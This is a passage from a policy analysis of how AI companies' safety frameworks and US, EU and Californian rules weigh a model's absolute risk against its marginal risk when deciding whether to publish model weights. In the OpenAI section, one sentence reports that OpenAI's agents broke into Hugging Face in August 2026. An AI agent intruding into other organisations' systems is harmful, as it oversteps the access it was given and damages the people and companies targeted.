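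| xAI, August 2025 | No competitor baseline reported | Nothing stated | None |

The entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon are based on the review by Williams and colleagues, and those companies may have changed their policies since October 2025. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

Google DeepMind's clause lets the company adjust how securely it guards its models against theft. If an open model already matches one of its closed models, a thief would gain little by stealing the closed one, so the company could relax its security. The clause doesn't let the company publish a model above the absolute hazard threshold H. The February 2025 version also made the company's adoption of its own protocols depend partly on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind dropped that line in September 2025 but kept the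 option of adjusting security levels.

Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison earlier, when they measure what a model can do. Microsoft considers "the marginal capability uplift" over other available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon looks for uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools". If an open model provides the same dangerous help, a model measured this way may appear to provide no uplift. Under this test, the company would then have no reason to keep its model closed, however dangerous both models are.

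xAI is not among the six companies that Williams and colleagues identified. Its framework of August 2025 instead set a target that its models should answer fewer than one in twenty requests for certain kinds of dangerous help. That target suits a model on xAI's own servers. It is nearly useless for deciding whether to open an old Grok model, because users can remove the refusals that the target measures.

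### Anthropic: report the absolute risk, but allow the comparison

Anthropic has changed its policy on when competitors' actions would let it loosen its own restrictions several times. Williams and colleagues trace the early versions. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to do so only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, it widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic argued that the added risk would be small, and promised to push for regulation in the United States at the same time.

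Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In the current version, 3.4, it says the previous policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. This description makes the old policy sound stricter than it was, because it leaves out the 2024 exception. Anthropic now publishes one list of protections that it expects to maintain whatever its competitors do, and another of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

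Its reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If careful companies pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. The argument is about continuing to work at the frontier, so it offers little support for opening a retired model.

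Under version 3.4, Anthropic must report on both kinds of risk. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which estimates the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk even if Anthropic's marginal contribution is small, which makes risk creep harder to hide.

Anthropic can still use the comparison to justify going ahead. If it finds that the absolute risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, and relies partly on marginal risk to continue, its report must also cover:

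- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how much the comparison affected its assessment
- the benefits of keeping its models available or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve the report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. When marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

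The extra approval is a real check because people who don't run the company day to day can refuse it. But somebody has to decide that the role was major, and the policy doesn't define "major". Avoiding the check unnoticed is harder because Anthropic must show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees and the trust can ask for an outside review.

Anthropic's policy defines marginal risk as the argument that the company's own risks look lower once we consider the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems. "Unavoidably" describes the risks from a published model better than those from a badly protected closed one, whose developer could still improve its safeguards.

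None of this is a procedure for opening an old model. Between its regular reports, Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. A retired flagship would not qualify, so that rule would not require Anthropic to explain its decision to open the model before people had downloaded the weights.

A bigger obstacle would be Anthropic's plan to maintain or improve protections, including classifiers and access controls, for models above CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. This plan is one of those that don't depend on competitors. Publishing such a model would remove those protections, so Anthropic's stated plan would be to keep it closed even if an equal model were already open. Anthropic could change the plan, but the board would have to approve the new policy in consultation with the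 trust, and Anthropic would have to publish it by the day it took effect.

Anthropic has also made commitments under which its competitors' safety can require it to raise its own standards. If it has strong evidence that all its leading rivals can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay its own models until it can. If it is clearly in the lead, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that its own catastrophic risk is contained. Both commitments apply only once models can automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, so they would not affect a decision about an older model with dangerous biology skills.

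### OpenAI: weaker safeguards, but still stronger than the rival's

The "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers cases where another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability, the framework's two levels of dangerous ability, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then lower the safeguards it requires in that field, but it must "rigorously confirm" that the release has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce the change. It must also keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and share evidence that they are.

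That last condition has a surprising result for open weights. Let S(m) be the strength of the safeguards that still protect OpenAI's model m from a capable misuser, and S(e) the same for a rival's model e. OpenAI may lower S(m) only as long as:

S(m) > S(e)

Suppose e is an open model above the hazard threshold. Its developer can't monitor or ban anyone, and people can remove its refusals, so S(e) is close to zero. If OpenAI publishes m, S(m) also falls close to zero, and the condition fails. The clause therefore lets OpenAI sell access to m with somewhat weaker filters, but it does not let OpenAI publish m just because e is already open.

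OpenAI could try to avoid this problem by arguing that its open model would have more durable protection, for example because the company had filtered dangerous biology out of the training data. But a model protected in this way might not be above the threshold, in which case OpenAI would not need the clause.

Rivals' releases also matter when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The group bases its decision on the model's capability, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. OpenAI doesn't attach the four conditions of the marginal-risk section to this step, so the group could treat a rival's release as a reason to accept weaker safeguards without OpenAI announcing an adjustment. The safeguards would still have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the group has plenty of room to decide what that means.

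For an old model, the rules about when to test matter more than the rules about rivals. OpenAI lists "releasing weights" among the changes to an existing model that can make its earlier safety reports inapplicable. It also says testers should match their methods to the access people will have, such as by fine-tuning the model if its weights will be public. The coalition that wants GPT-4o opened relies on the model's August 2024 rating, but that rating would not be enough if OpenAI thought a modified version had a plausible chance of reaching High. If that was unclear, the Safety Advisory Group would decide whether the framework applied.

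The framework would not address the harms alleged in the lawsuits over GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks because persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI says it separately studies how its models affect users' emotional well-being.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It sorts biological risk into three tiers and compares the middle one with tools available in 2021, as the *Preparedness Framework* does for High. It contains no clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards because of a rival. If the risk left after safeguards exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further measures. The two documents don't contradict each other, and when OpenAI (2026) published the newer one,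 it described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company was rewriting the older document because models were reaching the levels it describes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the revision emphasizes monitoring, alignment and security during training. OpenAI could not apply any of those measures to a model running on other people's computers. OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds on September 1, when, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra became its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

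The framework's treatment of old models will matter in practice for Astra. OpenAI will presumably have retired it in a year or two, and open models may have caught up with it by then. Under the framework's current wording, neither retirement nor comparable open models would allow OpenAI to publish a model it had rated at its highest level of danger.

### Meta: from "uniquely enable" to a new framework

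Meta's thresholds included a comparison with other models. The version of its *Frontier AI Framework* in use in 2025 defined them by the extent to which a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. Williams and colleagues report that a model reached the critical level only if the attack would not happen without that particular model.

This is a very permissive form of the relative test. On a literal reading, model m crosses the threshold only if both of these hold, where A is again everything already available:

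the attack is possible with A and m

the attack is not possible with A alone

Once A includes a matching open model, the attack is possible without m, so m can't cross the threshold. Meta could then publish m, even if both models would fail an absolute test.

The literal reading would even allow a model with a large marginal risk. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of success with existing tools and a 40% chance with m. The model makes success eight times as likely, but it doesn't *uniquely* enable the attack, which already had some chance of succeeding. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applied the wording, and the company may well have read it less literally.

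Under OpenAI's framework, a rival's release doesn't change the High level but may change the safeguards that OpenAI requires. Under Meta's old framework, the same release could mean that Meta's model had never crossed a threshold. That made Meta's rule much better suited to publishing weights, which was its business at the time. It also made the outcome depend on the order of releases. Two companies with equally dangerous unpublished models might each find that its own model would uniquely enable an attack, but once either published, the other would be free to publish too.

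Meta has since replaced that document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which defines catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, in chemistry and biology, and in loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Meta describes the new framework as significantly updated and more rigorous, and says it covers a broader set of risks, strengthens decisions about deployment and introduces regular safety reports. The same standards apply whether Meta publishes a model, offers it through an API or keeps it closed.

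A common standard should make publication harder than closed access, because monitoring can help a closed model meet the standard and a published model has none. But Meta does not list a new baseline among its improvements, so some form of the 2025 comparison may survive. The company's plans in the spring of 2026 also suggest this. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Meta wanted to make sure that versions of its next models did not add "new levels of safety risk" before publishing them. Taken literally, that would allow Meta to publish a model if people could already download others that pose the same dangers.

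Meta also has a commercial interest in an easy test. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg calling for the removal of "hurdles" that hold back American open models. Several other developers use available models as a baseline, so Meta's choices affect them too. When Meta publishes a stronger model, every model it matches provides less uplift by Microsoft's measure.

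### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework: a combined rule

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework specifically for open-weight models. They use the absolute test to decide whether a developer may release a model, and the relative test mainly to decide how thoroughly to examine it first.

For the absolute test, they sort models into three zones. A developer may release a green model with ordinary documentation and monitoring if the risk is acceptable even after people have removed its safeguards or retrained it for harm. A developer may release a yellow model only in stages, to selected users, or through an API while considering whether to publish it. A red model has crossed a red line in a field such as biology or hacking, and its developer must suspend the release.

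For the relative test, they compare the model with the closed frontier.

| Model's ability compared with the closed frontier | Checks before and after release | If the model crosses a red line |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Most intensive testing, outside audit, continuous monitoring | Suspend release |
| Level | Standard tests and shared safety guidance | Suspend release |
| Well behind | Simplified tests and self-governance by the developer community | Suspend release |

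The framework requires a developer to hold back a model that is above its red line, even if an open model already matches it. In this case the framework is stricter than Meta's old test, although one of the organisations behind it is known for publishing weights.

Tse and colleagues allow for the answer to change. They would suspend a red model "pending re-evaluation", and they judge danger partly by how well society can absorb it. If a careless developer published a model that could attack hospital equipment, and hospitals responded by replacing the equipment, a second model with the same ability might move out of the red zone. The reason would be the new equipment, so a developer could not cite the careless release as justification while the old equipment was still in place.

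The framework's weakness is that it sets the level of scrutiny by comparing a model with the closed frontier. Suppose closed models are far ahead in biology, the best open model is 18 months behind them, and a company wants to open a flagship that is 12 months behind. The framework might allow simplified tests, even though the release would give misusers six months of progress at once. It would be safer if scrutiny also rose as a model approached a red line or overtook the best open model. This would be a small change, since Tse and colleagues already recommend comparing models with existing tools.

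Tse and colleagues also recommend periodically reviewing whether a series of releases has changed the level at which a developer should stop, because a case-by-case rule would miss such a change. However, the framework is voluntary, and they accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. Their example of good practice is Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3, but it came before the framework, so it doesn't show that the company would suspend a planned release.

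### American policy: a relative test for publication

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised President Biden on whether to restrict open weights. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, considered restricting them, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended monitoring. The NTIA concluded that the evidence at the time was "not sufficient" to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

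The NTIA assessed open models by their marginal risk over existing technologies, among which it counted closed models. If an equally dangerous open model is already available, releasing another adds little risk, and the report gives the government little reason to stop it. The comparison with closed models could justify even the first open release of a dangerous model, unless officials allowed for the safeguards that make closed models harder to misuse. But the NTIA also wanted the government to develop risk thresholds and be ready to act when evidence crossed them, so it was advising the government to postpone an absolute test rather than reject one.

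Six months later, in January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a binding rule that compared closed models with open ones. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* mainly controlled exports of AI chips, but it also required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to most countries. It exempted weights that a company had "published" and closed models less powerful than the best open one.

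This was a moving baseline with no hazard threshold. The rule started from 10²⁶ operations of training compute, and whenever somebody published a stronger open model, the control would lift from all weaker closed models. A company would have needed no licence to export the weights of a closed model above H if a stronger open model existed. It could also have published those weights without a licence, whether or not an open model matched them.

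Together, these provisions meant that a company with the world's most capable model might have needed permission to send the weights to a single customer in India, but none to put them on a public website. The officials who wrote the rule were worried about rivals acquiring closed models, and judged that the benefits of open ones outweighed their risks for the time being. The exemption tied to the best open model is therefore a precedent for relaxing controls on closed weights, but not evidence of whether the government thought a particular open release was safe. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, days before most companies would have had to comply.

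### The EU Code of Practice: weaker security is not permission to publish

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. Developers must do this even if they release the model under an open licence. Companies can show they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which experts drew up and the European Commission published in July 2025.

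The Code also compares models with the best open model, but only for security. In Commitment 6, companies promise to protect their models against theft and unauthorised release. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. As in Google DeepMind's clause, the reasoning is that nobody needs to steal a model if they can download a better one.

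The exemption requires the closed model to be "inferior", so it does not apply if an open model only equals the closed one. The wording is less strict about *which* capabilities count. A closed model could be worse than an open one at most tasks but better at hacking, in which case the company should not relax its security because of the lower average. A sensible reading would require the open model to be better at everything dangerous, but the sentence does not state this.

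If a better open model has overtaken a closed model above H, the Code would let the company spend less on guarding the closed model's weights. This would not by itself let the company publish them, because a separate commitment requires it to decide whether the systemic risks are acceptable and to hold the model back if they are not. Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether a company may count competitors' models in that decision.

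Another part of the Code suggests a cautious answer. A company can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but only if the reference model's risks are acceptable. An open model above a hazard threshold would be a poor reference, because the company would have good grounds to think its risks were unacceptable. European transport regulation similarly compares a new system with existing ones that are considered safe. The Code's provision doesn't settle the question for every model, since it was written to save work rather than to regulate publication.

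The Code does not relax its requirements for a model just because it is old. A company has to keep protecting a model's weights until it publishes or securely deletes them, unless the exemption for inferior models applies. The AI Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the European market before August 2, 2025, including GPT-4o.

### California's SB 53: an open model doesn't count as a public source

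California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon.

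The law does not count risks from information that a model provides if the public can get it in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Foundation models are general-purpose AI models, and they include all the models at issue here. A model that repeats a textbook's explanation therefore creates no catastrophic risk under the law by doing so. The exclusion does not apply if the only other source is a rival's open model.

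This is the clearest rejection of the "already available" argument in any of these texts. Under California's law, a model above H remains a catastrophic risk even if an equally dangerous model is easily available. The exclusion also covers only information, so it doesn't apply when a model carries out a cyberattack by itself.

An open model could still weaken the rule if people used it to write detailed instructions and posted them on ordinary websites. The instructions would then be available from a source that is not a foundation model, so a later model that repeated them might fall under the exclusion.

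SB 53's definition is strict, but the law does not forbid anyone to publish a model. It requires the largest frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and to report on the risks of each new frontier model when they release it. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation. A company opening a model above H would have to assess it as dangerous even if the model had an open match, but could still release it if the company's own framework allowed that.

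The law therefore gives more force to a company's existing promises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a fixed 2021 baseline and no clause on rivals, is its official framework under SB 53. If OpenAI published a model whose remaining risk exceeded the level the framework accepts, it could be breaking California law as well as its own policy. It could revise the framework first, but it would have to publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

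Many older models fall outside SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. GPT-4o was probably trained with fewer. OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* has no such threshold, so it may cover GPT-4o even if the law does not.

Two American bills came closer to an absolute rule on release. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have banned developers from making a covered model available if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Like SB 53, it had an exclusion for public information, but it ruled out only the large models it covered as sources, so information from a smaller open model could have counted as already available. SB 53 ruled out smaller models as sources too, but dropped the ban.

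New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. In June 2025, legislators passed a version that would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This prohibition could have stopped the release of a model above H even if an open model matched it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to SB 53.

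According to Tse and colleagues, China's national cybersecurity standards committee has asked model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, state prohibited uses and tell users about the risks. These requests concern how developers release models, and don't include a waiting period or a level of ability above which developers must keep the weights closed.
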